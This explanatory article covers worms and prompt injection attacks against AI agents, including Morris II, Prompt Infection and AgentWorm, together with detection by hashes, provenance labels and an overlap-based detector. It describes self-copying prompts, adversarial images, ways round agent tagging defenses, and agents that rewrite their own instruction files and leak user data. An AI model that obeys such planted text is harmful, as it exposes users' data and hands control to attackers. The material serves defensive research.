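# Malicious software that targets AI agents, and the detection of tampering with their data and models

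## What an agent stores and how it can be tampered with

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and do jobs that take many steps. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs the tools its output calls for and saves the results. Agents write code, answer mail and manage calendars. To do this over weeks, they keep files that hold standing instructions, notes about their users, searchable collections of documents and add-ons from outside developers. An attacker who can change one of these files can change the agent's later behavior.

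Malicious software aimed at agents works through this stored material. Some of this software is ordinary code that searches a computer for an agent's files, and some is only English sentences. Defenders try to detect it by looking for changes in the stored material, which is easy for some kinds of material and very hard for others.

### One agent, one session

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. It has had two earlier names, which appear in the title of Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*. Its owner writes to it through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp, and it can run shell commands, drive a browser and manage files. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of an attack on OpenClaw, reports over 40,000 active instances, based on the project's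 own telemetry. Researchers staged several of the attacks described below on OpenClaw.

Most of what distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another is stored as plain text in a folder called the workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, and SOUL.md describes the persona, tone and boundaries. IDENTITY.md gives the agent's name, USER.md lists the owner's preferences, and MEMORY.md records facts and decisions to keep long term. A subfolder holds one file of notes per day.

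Suppose the owner asks the agent to compare two train fares. The harness opens a session, reads those files from disk and pastes them in front of the owner's message. By default it cuts any one file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000. The model's context is everything it receives for one step of work. The model then produces a request to open a web page. The harness fetches the page, adds its text to the context and runs the model again, and this repeats until the model produces an answer. Other agents build their context in much the same way. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) describes a general design that combines conversation history, passages from searchable databases, long-term memories and company records.

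Some information from a session outlasts it. The agent may add a line to the day's notes, such as that the owner prefers morning trains, and the harness saves a transcript. When a conversation grows too long for the context, the harness first runs a silent turn in which the model saves anything important, then replaces the conversation with a summary. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* also describes "dreaming", a scheduled background job that scores the accumulated notes and moves those that qualify into MEMORY.md. The model itself retains nothing from one session to the next, so continuity depends on these files, as OpenClaw's default instructions to the agent state.

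### The stores and who can write to them

| Store | What it holds | Who normally writes to it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how the model turns input into output | The developer that trains the model | At every step |
| Configuration files | Standing instructions and settings | The owner, and sometimes the agent | At the start of each session |
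| Memory | Notes about the user and past work | The agent, background jobs, the owner | At the start of a session, or after a search |
| Retrieval store | Documents that the harness can search and copy into the context | Anyone with permission to add documents | When a search finds a match |
| Tools and add-ons | Programs the agent can run, and packaged instructions for using them | Outside developers; the owner installs them | When the model calls or reads them |
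| Harness code | The program that runs all of the above | The project's maintainers, through updates | Always |

An agent's daily work does not change its model's weights. Many owners don't have a copy of them, because a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its own servers. An owner who runs an open model at home has the weights in one very large file, which anyone with write access to the disk can replace. Nobody can read that file as they would a page of instructions.

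Configuration files, by contrast, are short, legible and powerful. The table of permissions in OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists the writer of AGENTS.md as "human only", but OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that a session can still edit workspace files if its tools permit it. Under the default instructions, the agent should also keep SOUL.md current and tell the user about any change. The agent can therefore edit these files itself, prompted by something it has just read. The main settings file is outside the workspace, but the workspace is only the default directory. Unless the owner turns on a sandbox, a tool can use a full file path to reach other parts of the machine.

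Memory and the retrieval store overlap, since a harness usually indexes an agent's notes for search. OpenClaw searches its daily notes by meaning as well as by exact words, and can include transcripts of old conversations. The project's documentation is inconsistent about whether the notes also load without a search. According to the memory overview, today's and yesterday's notes load when the user starts a new session with a reset command, but according to the architecture page, daily notes load only on recall. Automatic loading would help an attacker, because a planted note could reach the agent without a matching search.

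Add-ons for OpenClaw come in two main forms, skills and plugins. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the harness puts only a short list of skills in the context, and the model opens the full text when a skill looks relevant. If two skills share a name, the copy in the workspace takes precedence over the one that came with the program, so anyone who can write to the workspace can override a skill without deleting the original. A plugin is program code that runs inside the harness process, with the harness's powers. OpenClaw's security guidance advises owners to treat both plugins and skill folders as trusted code, and the harness scans a plugin for dangerous code before installing it. In a March 2026 release, Zhang and colleagues found that packages from the project's public marketplace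 ran with the agent's full privileges and without any signature check.

Text can be stored in more places than the table's six rows show. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, wrote a program that analyzes an agent's source code to trace every route by which a stored file can reach the model. It found 31 such files in three open-source frameworks, with 8 to 12 in each. They left the frameworks unnamed while the maintainers worked on fixes. Their general list of places where text can be stored includes instructions, memory, scheduled task lists, cached summaries and shared communication logs.

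### Why text can work as a program

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. When a program mixes them, an attacker may be able to pass off instructions as data. For example, a web form might look up a customer by name in a database. If the programmer inserts the typed name directly into the database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will execute it. Security engineers call this SQL injection, after the database language. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database engine never interprets the name as a command.

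The harness puts the owner's request, the configuration files and the text of a stranger's web page into one sequence. The language model predicts what comes next from all of it, with no separate channel for instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. If the model complies, it has treated text in the material it was given to read as an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

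Developers reduce the success rate of prompt injection by training models to give the owner's instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction in a document, and by marking outside material as data before the model receives it. OpenClaw, for example, puts boundary markers around web pages and attachments. These measures are only partial because the model's underlying mechanism does not separate instructions from data, and David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection was. Filters for known phrases are less effective, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He advises assuming that the model can be confused and limiting what it can do in that state. OpenClaw gives similar advice and adds that locking out strangers does not solve the problem. OpenClaw's *Security* describes defaults under which most chat channels answer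 an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent, but a hostile instruction can still arrive in a web page that the owner asked the agent to summarise.

An injection that lasts for one conversation is a nuisance with an end. Storage removes the end. Zha and Wang write the dangerous sequence as

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

where W(f) is a write of attacker-influenced text into some stored file f, R(f) is a later read that puts f back in front of the model, A is a high-risk action such as running a command or messaging another agent, and ≺ means "happens before". They argue that the read deserves more attention than security engineers usually give it. In a conventional system, reading a hostile file mostly raises questions of secrecy, whereas here the read changes the component that decides what to do next. A file that an attacker has altered but that never re-enters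 the context does nothing through the model.

### Theft, tampering and the kinds of malware

Theft, tampering and poisoning need separate terms because different checks apply to them. Theft copies data out, as when a program uploads an agent's notes and passwords. It can leave every file unchanged, so comparing files will not reveal it. Tampering is an unauthorised change to stored data, instructions, code or weights, such as an extra line in AGENTS.md. Poisoning is tampering through the system's normal operation, in which an attacker supplies false or hostile material and the agent stores it or a developer trains on it. In an example on OpenClaw's architecture page, a web page contains a request to note, as important, that one should always run scripts from a certain site. An agent that saves this in its summary has written the hostile line itself, using its normal tools and permissions.

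The terms for older malware also apply to agents, with small changes. A virus attaches itself to a host file and spreads when somebody opens or runs that file, as the Concept virus did with Microsoft Word documents in 1995. A worm makes its host copy it to other hosts, as the Morris worm did between computers on the early internet in 1988. Among agents, a worm can spread when one sends a message to another. A backdoor in a model is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and it does not need to spread. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except the employees of one named company. The payload of any of these attacks is the part that carries out the attacker's goal, as distinct from the part that spreads the attack.

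### Hashes, signatures, provenance and snapshots

The simplest check for tampering uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The owner computes the hash while the file is intact and stores it where an intruder cannot reach it. Later, the owner computes the hash again and compares it with this trusted record, called the baseline.

A toy version shows why one character is enough. Let a configuration file contain the single line "do not send mail". Each character has a standard number (t is 116, w is 119). Start with h₀ = 0 and, for each character number cᵢ in turn, compute

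hᵢ = (31 · hᵢ₋₁ + cᵢ) mod 9973

where "mod 9973" means keeping the remainder after division by 9973. After "do no" the running value is 2239. The t gives 31 · 2239 + 116 = 69,525, which leaves 9687. An attacker changes the t to a w, so that the line becomes "do now send mail", and the same step leaves 9690. The two values differ by only 3, but ten characters are still to come, and each one multiplies the difference by 31 and wraps it round again. The original line ends at 2592 and the altered one at 9417. A tired reader could pass over that w. A comparison of the two numbers cannot.

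Because this hash has only 9973 possible results, an attacker could try variants of the hostile line until one matched. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose results have 64 hexadecimal digits, and nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 result. The SHA-256 result for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the result for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. When OpenClaw's background job rewrites MEMORY.md, it checks just before replacing the file that the file's hash still equals the one from the start of the job, and abandons the rewrite if something else has changed the file. This prevents one editor from overwriting another's changes, but it doesn't protect against a hostile line that was already in the file when the job began.

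Checking a hash requires a trustworthy copy of the correct value, and digital signatures address this practical weakness. The publisher of an add-on combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this content. The same public key works for every future release. The check still passes if a thief signs something with a stolen key or the publisher signs something harmful.

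Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and what has been done to it. OpenClaw labels entries in its memory index as coming from the owner, the agent, an untrusted source or the system. It stores the labels in database fields that the model cannot write to by producing text, and the background job does not promote entries labeled untrusted. Zhang and colleagues had found that the harness loaded all workspace files with equal trust and without checking their integrity. OpenClaw now leaves MEMORY.md and USER.md out of the automatic context if its records mark them as untrusted, but AGENTS.md still loads every time. OpenClaw's developers caution that these restrictions do not protect the agent from every poisoning attack.

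A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment, which the owner can use to restore the system. OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private repository under Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Git can also show which lines changed between two versions, whereas a hash alone shows only that something changed. The repository does not include the settings file, the credentials or the session database, because they lie outside the workspace. All these checks assume that the machine running them has not been tampered with. Hardware makers address this problem through attestation, a signed report of which software a machine has loaded.

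Even if the machine reports hashes correctly, a matching hash does not show that the original file was clean. If AGENTS.md already contained the hostile line when the owner first computed the hash, the attacker's version will pass every later check. The same applies to an add-on that was malicious in its first release.

A hash also cannot show whether a legitimate change was wise. Zhang and colleagues note that users commonly put directives such as "default to action, not permission" in their configuration files. If an owner adds that line and records a new baseline, the file will match its hash, but the agent will be easier to hijack. Memory files are even harder to check this way because they are supposed to change. The hash of MEMORY.md will differ after almost every successful nightly consolidation, whether the new line records a preference for morning trains or an instruction from a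 web page.

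## The Morris II worm in email assistants

A worm for AI agents can consist entirely of text. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) presented Morris II, the first such worm designed to spread between AI applications. It infected email assistants that use a language model to draft replies from a user's past correspondence. An infected message caused the model to copy the worm's text into a reply, which carried it to another person's assistant.

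### The 1988 worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the original Morris worm on 2 November 1988 from a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It spread between VAX and Sun-3 computers running Berkeley Unix, and one guess at the time was that it reached a tenth of the machines on the internet. It carried no destructive payload, but it infected the same machines repeatedly, and the accumulated copies slowed them severely. A US appeals court later estimated that removing it cost between $200 and $53,000 per installation. Morris became the first person tried and convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

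Morris II is named after the 1988 Morris worm because Cornell students developed both. Neither worm needs its victim to click on anything, and both turn data into instructions. One way the 1988 worm entered machines was through a buffer overflow. It sent a program more text than the program had reserved space for, and the excess overwrote memory that controlled what the computer would run next. Cohen and colleagues compare their method to buffer overflows and SQL injection. They argue that an ordinary prompt makes a model produce data, whereas theirs makes it produce another prompt.

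### From one archive to the next

Suppose Priya and Tom each use an email assistant that saves all their mail in a database and searches that database whenever it drafts a reply.

1. The attacker emails Priya. The message opens with ordinary business text, and the worm's instructions follow. Priya's assistant files it with the rest of her mail.
2. A few days later Tom writes to Priya. The harness searches her store for the messages most similar to Tom's, and the attacker's message is one of them.
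3. The harness puts Tom's message and the search results into one context and asks the model for a reply. The model answers Tom, but it also follows the planted instructions. It lists phone numbers and addresses from Priya's other mail and copies the instructions themselves in full.
4. Priya's assistant sends the reply, and Tom's assistant files it. The next person who writes to Tom may receive the worm from him.

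In Zha and Wang's sequence, filing the message is the write, the search is the read, and sending the reply is the high-risk action. Nobody has broken into Priya's computer. The hash of her store changes in normal use, as a memory file's does, so a changed hash alone doesn't show tampering.

The stolen data goes to Tom. The worm's text can influence what the model writes, but the mail program sets the reply's recipient, so the attacker receives nothing unless an infected user happens to write to them. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the harm as embarrassment, because one user's private information is exposed to others.

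### Two probabilities that multiply

The worm fails if the search does not return it, and it also fails if the model reads it without copying it. Let r be the probability that the search returns the infected message, and c the probability that the model then copies the worm and carries out its task. The probability that one reply infects its recipient is

p = r × c

If a designer sets the harness to retrieve more messages for each reply, the infected one is more likely to be among them. But the model then has a longer context to work through, and may copy the worm inaccurately or ignore it.

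Cohen and colleagues measured both effects on 50 real emails from one author's academic account, half of them received and half sent. Each received message served in turn as the new email, while the store held the other 49 messages and the worm. They repeated this with ten context sizes, from 5 messages to 50, on two models, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They counted a copy only if it was exact, and counted the theft as successful if the reply contained at least one sensitive item from the retrieved mail. The middle columns below give their ranges for Gemini Pro, and the last column gives the product of illustrative values from within those ranges.

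| Messages retrieved | r: search returns the worm | c: model copies it and leaks data | Example of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |

If Priya's assistant answers 40 different people in a day, these values give 4, about 10 and about 4 new infections, so the middle setting is the most dangerous. GPT-4 also copied the worm every time when it received 5 to 10 messages, but less reliably when it received more. The position of the infected message affected Gemini Pro's results in contexts of 30 and 50 messages but made no difference to GPT-4's.

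A search that returns 5 to 15 of 50 messages would include a randomly chosen one 10% to 30% of the time. It returned the worm only 5% to 10% of the time, so the infected message was a worse match than the average email. A real mailbox may hold tens of thousands of messages while the harness still retrieves only a few, so r would be far smaller unless the attacker wrote the message's opening to suit the victim's correspondence. A worm that writes itself into a configuration file avoids this obstacle because the file loads without a search.

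### The image variant

The second version of Morris II spreads without a retrieval store. It attacks an assistant that uses a model to sort each incoming message into mail to forward, mail to answer and spam, and then acts on the result. Cohen and colleagues took a real Black Friday advertisement from the drone maker DJI, which the model had classed as spam, and altered the pixels of the attached picture until the model classed the email as mail to forward. The assistant forwarded it to other users, whose assistants would do the same.

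Cohen and colleagues found the right pixels with a known technique that makes many tiny changes, each in the direction that makes the desired output more likely. In tests on ten other pictures, the technique changed over 90% of the pixels on average, but by amounts too small to notice. It became less reliable as the hidden text grew longer. It also requires a copy of the model, or a similar enough one, and they used LLaVA, which anyone can download.

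This variant spreads as soon as it arrives, while the text variant spreads only when the next relevant email arrives. The payload is the advertisement. Cohen and colleagues examined which recipients the model chose when given eight recent emails. It chose the correspondents in the first three positions less than 34% of the time and those in the last five more than half the time. They did not measure a rate of spread, because the classification automatically triggers forwarding.

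### The Enron experiments

In a January 2025 revision of their paper, Cohen and colleagues repeated the text attack on a larger scale with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They built an archive of 100 messages for each of 20 employees from the internal mail of the energy company Enron. The assistant answered received mail, expanded short drafts and wrote new messages from a subject line. With 20 messages in the context, replies and expanded drafts passed on the worm about 20% of the time. New messages did so less often, because their subject lines had little in common with the worm's text. A search that returns 20 of roughly 100 messages would include a random one a fifth of the time, so retrieval no better than chance, combined with nearly perfect copying, would be enough to produce the 20% rate.

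The opening of the infected message strongly affected how often it was retrieved. When the search returned 70% of the archive, a message that began with Wikipedia's paragraph on Enron appeared in 77.1% of searches, and one that began with congratulations appeared in 19.5%. The embedding algorithm, which turns each message into a list of numbers so that the harness can compare meanings, also affected retrieval. When the search returned 60% of the archive, the worm appeared in 57.1% of searches with an algorithm from Google and 19.9% with a small open one. An attacker who knows an organisation's name and business can therefore improve r, but can't be sure by how much without knowing which algorithm the assistant uses.

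The next test measured whether the worm's text survives repeated copying. Cohen and colleagues passed the worm through chains of 20 employees, 50 times, with the infected message always in the context. The model copied the worm and leaked data in over 90% of cases up to the eleventh hop. By the twentieth hop, the rate had dropped to between 40% and 80%, depending on the size of the context. With ten messages in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to 64%. In a separate test in which the worm collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses were wrong with 10 messages in the context, and 37% with 100. The model had often made up an address from an employee's name.

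The study's overall success rate is the product of three separate rates, for retrieval, copying and theft. The product is exact only if copying and theft succeed independently. If each succeeds 80% of the time and they always succeed together, the true joint rate is 80%, but the product is 64%. The earlier version, from 2024, measured copying and theft together, which avoids this problem.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at a security conference, has a new subtitle and renames the worm RAGworm, after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical term for answering from retrieved documents. It reports that each compromised client compromises 20 new clients within the first one to three days. If one email in five succeeded, that would take about 100 assisted emails to people whose assistants were not yet compromised.

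The original experiments used email assistants that the researchers wrote themselves from published sample code, not commercial products. To avoid releasing the worm, the researchers ran the victims in the 2024 experiments as virtual machines on their own laptops. The assistants sent replies without human approval. A person reviewing each draft could have seen a paragraph of strange instructions and a list of phone numbers. Google received the findings before publication and classed the behavior as intended, but its AI red team then asked for a meeting.

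The models tested are also old. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro date from 2023, and those in the revision date from 2024. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the email attack on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024, and found that it still worked. These results don't show how often the attack would work on the models of 2026, which other researchers have tested in different settings. Later worms have also spread by other routes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration that spread between coding assistants through shared code repositories. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different threat, a worm that runs its own language model to devise a new attack for each computer. Morris II instead uses its victims' models and sends them all the same instructions.

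### The Virtual Donkey

A worm that spreads by copying itself has to leave a copy in the output. Cohen and colleagues used this to build a detector called the Virtual Donkey, named after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It compares each draft with every email that the model received as input. Three standard formulas score the overlap: BLEU counts shared runs of words, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and METEOR also counts near matches. The detector passes the highest score from each formula to a small statistical classifier, which determines whether to warn the user. The detector is fast and takes little computation because it needs no second call to a language model.

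Cohen and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 10,000 Enron drafts, half of them infected. It caught every worm in the test portion and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless drafts (a true-positive rate of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.015). Real mail would contain a far smaller share of worms than the test set. If one draft in 10,000 were infected, the detector would flag that draft and about 150 harmless ones, and users might soon ignore the warnings.

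The same classifier performed worse on unfamiliar material. Cohen and colleagues changed the worm's task, then its jailbreak (the part that gets the model to ignore its usual rules), and finally the mail, using Hillary Clinton's published emails. They report results at the classifier's default threshold and at a threshold low enough to catch every worm.

| Test material | Worms caught, default threshold | False alarms, default threshold | False alarms when catching every worm |
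|---|---|---|---|
| Enron mail, original worm | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that adopts a cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails, original worm | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

Cohen and colleagues call the detector robust to unfamiliar worms. The results in the default columns support this for new tasks and jailbreaks, but on the Clinton emails the detector missed about one worm in 16 and flagged one harmless draft in eight. Catching every worm would mean flagging most harmless drafts in three of the five unfamiliar tests.

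However, stopping an outbreak does not require perfect detection. Suppose each infected assistant would otherwise infect 20 others in total, and users heed every warning. With 98.8% detection, each would infect an average of 0.24 others, and the outbreak would die out. With 93.6% detection, the average would be 1.28, and the outbreak would continue to grow, though slowly. The infected message also stays in the store after a warning, so a later search can return it again. But the owner could use the detector's scores to find which stored message the draft resembled and delete it.

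Paraphrasing is a more serious problem. An exact copy of the sentence "please send the signed report to Anna by noon" shares all eight of its pairs of adjacent words. The paraphrase "Anna should get the signed report before midday" has seven pairs and shares only two, "the signed" and "signed report". A worm that made the model reword its instructions at each hop would lower the scores in the same way, although METEOR's allowance for near matches might catch some rewording. Cohen and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the detector and acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to them. Paraphrasing is also risky for the attacker, because each new wording has to work on the next model and errors could build up from hop to hop.

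Paraphrasing can also serve as a defense. The 2024 version suggests rewriting everything the model produces so that no passage survives intact. This would stop a worm that depends on its exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase would still contain the worm's instructions. Another suggestion is to stop adding new mail to the store, which would prevent infection but leave the assistant unable to use recent correspondence. The revision also considers storing mail only from known senders. That might stop the attacker's first message, but after one hop the worm arrives from a real colleague's account.

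### Prompt Infection and messages labelled by origin

Some applications divide a job among several agents that pass messages to one another. For example, one reads a document, another queries a database and a third writes code. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that a self-copying prompt can travel directly from agent to agent, without first being stored in an archive and retrieved by a search. The attacker plants it in a web page, PDF or email that the first agent reads. Each agent drops its own job, does the part of the attack that suits its tools and passes the prompt on. To steal data, the database agent adds records to the message and the coding agent writes a program to send them out. In other attacks, the last agent leaves the prompt out of its response, so the user sees only the final output, such as a malicious link.

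Lee and Tiwari tested self-copying prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 with 120 user requests. They compared these with an attack that could pass an instruction on once but did not copy itself. When every agent could see all messages, copying raised the success of scams, malicious links and manipulated content by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5. It made data theft slightly less successful in longer chains, where each agent had to copy the prompt as well as do its part of the theft. When agents saw only some of the earlier messages, self-copying attacks succeeded about 20% less often, but the version without copying often failed to get past the second agent.

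GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at ignoring the planted text, but once infected it carried out the attack more accurately. Lee and Tiwari conclude that a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

Retrieval also affected the spread when Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and an importance score from 1 to 10 that the model assigned. GPT-4o gave the infected text an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a sentence asking for the top rating. The score rose to 10, and the infection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town within about five turns and all 50 in the largest within about eleven. The text could influence its importance score directly, whereas the attacker in Morris II could improve retrieval only by matching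 the subject of future mail.

Lee and Tiwari's defence, LLM Tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next model can distinguish another agent's output from a user's request. On its own, it lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%. Another defence, called marking, inserts a special symbol into agents' messages to distinguish them from the user's. It stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari put underscores between the words of the infected prompt, after which 76% succeeded. Combining tagging with marking blocked every attack, and combining tagging with an instruction never to modify the user's request let 3% through. All these attacks were handwritten, and Lee and Tiwari warn that prompts generated by algorithm may get past the defences.

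The model may disregard such a label, which is only more text in its context. The label also records only the last sender. When an infected database agent passes on a prompt from a stranger's PDF, the label correctly names the database agent, but the next agent has no record that the prompt came from outside.

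## The AgentWorm attack on agent configuration files

Unlike Morris II, a worm that writes itself into a configuration file does not depend on a search. Zhang and colleagues built such a worm for OpenClaw and released their study, *ClawWorm*, in March 2026. They later retitled the study *AgentWorm* and added a fifth model, tests of defenses and a trial on a second agent framework. They ran the OpenClaw experiments on their own machines in an isolated network, without changing OpenClaw's code or default safeguards.

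### How a message becomes a standing instruction

The worm targets AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions. OpenClaw puts this file into the system prompt on the first turn of a new session. Models learn to treat the system prompt as coming from whoever runs them, so they are more likely to follow a line in AGENTS.md than the same line in a stranger's message.

Infection starts in a chat that an infected agent shares with a clean one. The infected agent sends a message with a few lines of text, presented as setup steps that belong in AGENTS.md. If the clean agent's model accepts the request, it calls the file-editing tool and adds the lines. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from a jailbreak because the model does not abandon its safety rules. Its written reasoning treats the edit as a routine configuration update.

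The added lines contain two standing instructions, each of which can work without the other. One tells the agent to run the payload whenever a session begins, and the other tells it to pass the lines on when it replies or uses a tool in a shared channel.

Zhang and colleagues published a log of the attack passing from one agent to a second and then to a third, with no action by the attacker after the first infection. The infected agent greeted a newcomer to the chat with the request, and 25 seconds later the newcomer had edited its own configuration file. When a third agent joined, the second sent it the same request within 35 seconds.

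The worm can travel by three routes. In the direct route, the lines are in the message; in the web route, they are on a page that the agent reads; and in the add-on route, they are in a skill package. The web and add-on routes copy the text accurately because it sits in a file that no model has to rewrite. The direct route relies on a model to reproduce the text, and the worm includes a step to catch errors. The infected agent asks its target to quote the updated file, compares the quotation with the original word by word, and sends corrections.

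### The 2,250 trials

Zhang and colleagues combined each of the three routes with three payloads. One collected information identifying the host machine, and another wasted its computing resources. The third made the agent fetch new instructions from a web address the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the agent's behavior later without infecting it again. They ran 50 trials of each combination on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

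The researchers scripted the first agent's infection, the web pages, the add-on packages and the routine test prompts, and left everything else to the models. An infected agent had up to three attempts at each target, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt. A trial succeeded only if the worm's text appeared in the target's AGENTS.md, the payload left its marker on the disk after the researchers restarted the session, and the target's reply to a harmless prompt in a new channel carried the worm.

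Overall, 63% of trials passed all three. The table gives the results for the four models in the original version.

| Model | Web page | Add-on package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

The fifth model must have scored between 54% and 60% for the overall figure to be 63%. Zhang and colleagues chose the original four from the ten models that OpenClaw users ran most through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. Claude models also ranked high, but access restrictions and usage policies prevented automated testing from the researchers' location, so the results don't show how well Claude would have resisted the attack.

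Across all five models, the add-on route succeeded 82% of the time. The contrast between routes was clearest in GLM-5, which resisted most requests that came through a chat or a web page but followed nearly all that came in a package. The researchers had installed the packages in advance, so the 82% does not account for the chance that an owner or agent would never have installed them. It is therefore not directly comparable with the rates for the other two routes.

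Success depended on the payload in Zhang and colleagues' own results, although they conclude that it did not. On the original four models, the payload that identified the machine succeeded in 71% of trials and the one that fetched instructions in 59%. With 600 trials of each, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. For GLM-5 in the direct route, the rates were 62% and 16%.

Repeated attempts raised the worm's success rate on every model. On Kimi-K2.5, the rate rose from 22% after one attempt to 40% after up to three, and on GLM-5 from 48% to 56%. If each attempt had independently had the same chance of success, three attempts would have raised the rate to 53% on Kimi-K2.5 and 86% on GLM-5. A model that refused a request once therefore tended to refuse it again.

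In a further 90 trials, ten for each combination of route and payload, Zhang and colleagues restarted each infected agent five times. The worm was still in AGENTS.md after the fifth restart in all 90 trials. Its payload ran on 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route.

They then measured how far the worm would travel unaided, in 90 chains of up to five hops.

| Route | Mean hops completed (maximum 5) | Success at each hop |
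|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 | 86% |
| Add-on package | 4.8 | 96% |
| Direct message | 3.0 | 74% |

The add-on chains almost reached the limit of the experiment, so they might have gone much further. In the direct route, successive models reworded the text, gradually turning a coordinator's order into a peer's suggestion. This made the worm less persuasive, though rewording might also help a worm evade the Virtual Donkey.

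### Carriers that do not run the payload

The three checks measured different stages, and the models failed at different ones.

| Model | Text saved in AGENTS.md | Payload ran after restart | Worm passed on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Kimi-K2.5 accepted the text about as often as GLM-5, but after the restart it often blocked the suspicious commands. The payload then did nothing, but the instruction about conversations stayed in effect. Zhang and colleagues call such agents asymptomatic carriers. The difference between the last two columns shows roughly how common they were. Kimi-K2.5 passed on the worm in about 15% of its trials even though another stage, usually the payload, had failed. For the other three models, the figure was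 7% to 11%.

A carrier is hard to notice from its behavior. It runs no strange commands and uses no unusual amount of computing power, so an owner who monitors commands would see nothing wrong. The evidence is in AGENTS.md. Unlike a memory file, AGENTS.md should change only when the owner edits it, so comparing its hash with a saved one would reveal the tampering at once. The saved hash would have to be stored where the agent cannot edit it. The original version of the study recommended checking configuration files this way, but Zhang and colleagues did not test a hash check as a defense.

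### How much cleaning stops an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used an epidemic model to estimate how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents, each in contact with k others per cycle. A cycle is a period of interaction whose length they did not specify. In their original model, infected agents never recovered, so any success rate above zero eventually infected every agent. At k = 5, agents running Minimax-M2.5 were all infected within about five cycles.

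The revised model adds cleaning. In each cycle, owners clean a share γ of the infected agents, which can then catch the worm again. Let s be the probability that a contact leads to infection. One infected agent among clean ones becomes 1 + ks infected agents after a cycle, which corresponds to a continuous growth rate of

β = ln(1 + ks)

Cleaning leaves a share 1 − γ of the infected agents, which corresponds to a removal rate of

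μ = −ln(1 − γ)

As the infected share i rises, more contacts fall on agents that already have the worm, and growth slows in proportion to the clean share, 1 − i. The infected share therefore changes at the rate

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − μi

It stops changing when infection and cleaning balance, at i = 1 − μ/β.

Kimi-K2.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the study, s = 0.40. With k = 5, this gives β = ln 3 ≈ 1.099. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, μ = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.051, and the infected share would still settle at 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%.

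The infection dies out once removal is at least as fast as growth. Setting μ equal to β gives 1/(1 − γ) = 1 + ks, and hence a threshold of

γ = 1 − 1/(1 + ks)

For Kimi-K2.5, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 67%. Each infected agent becomes three in a cycle, so owners must clean two of every three to keep the number of infected agents constant, and more than that to reduce it. For Minimax-M2.5, with s = 0.84, the threshold is about 81%.

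| Success rate s | Contacts k | Infected share if owners clean 5% | Infected share if owners clean 50% | Cleaning needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
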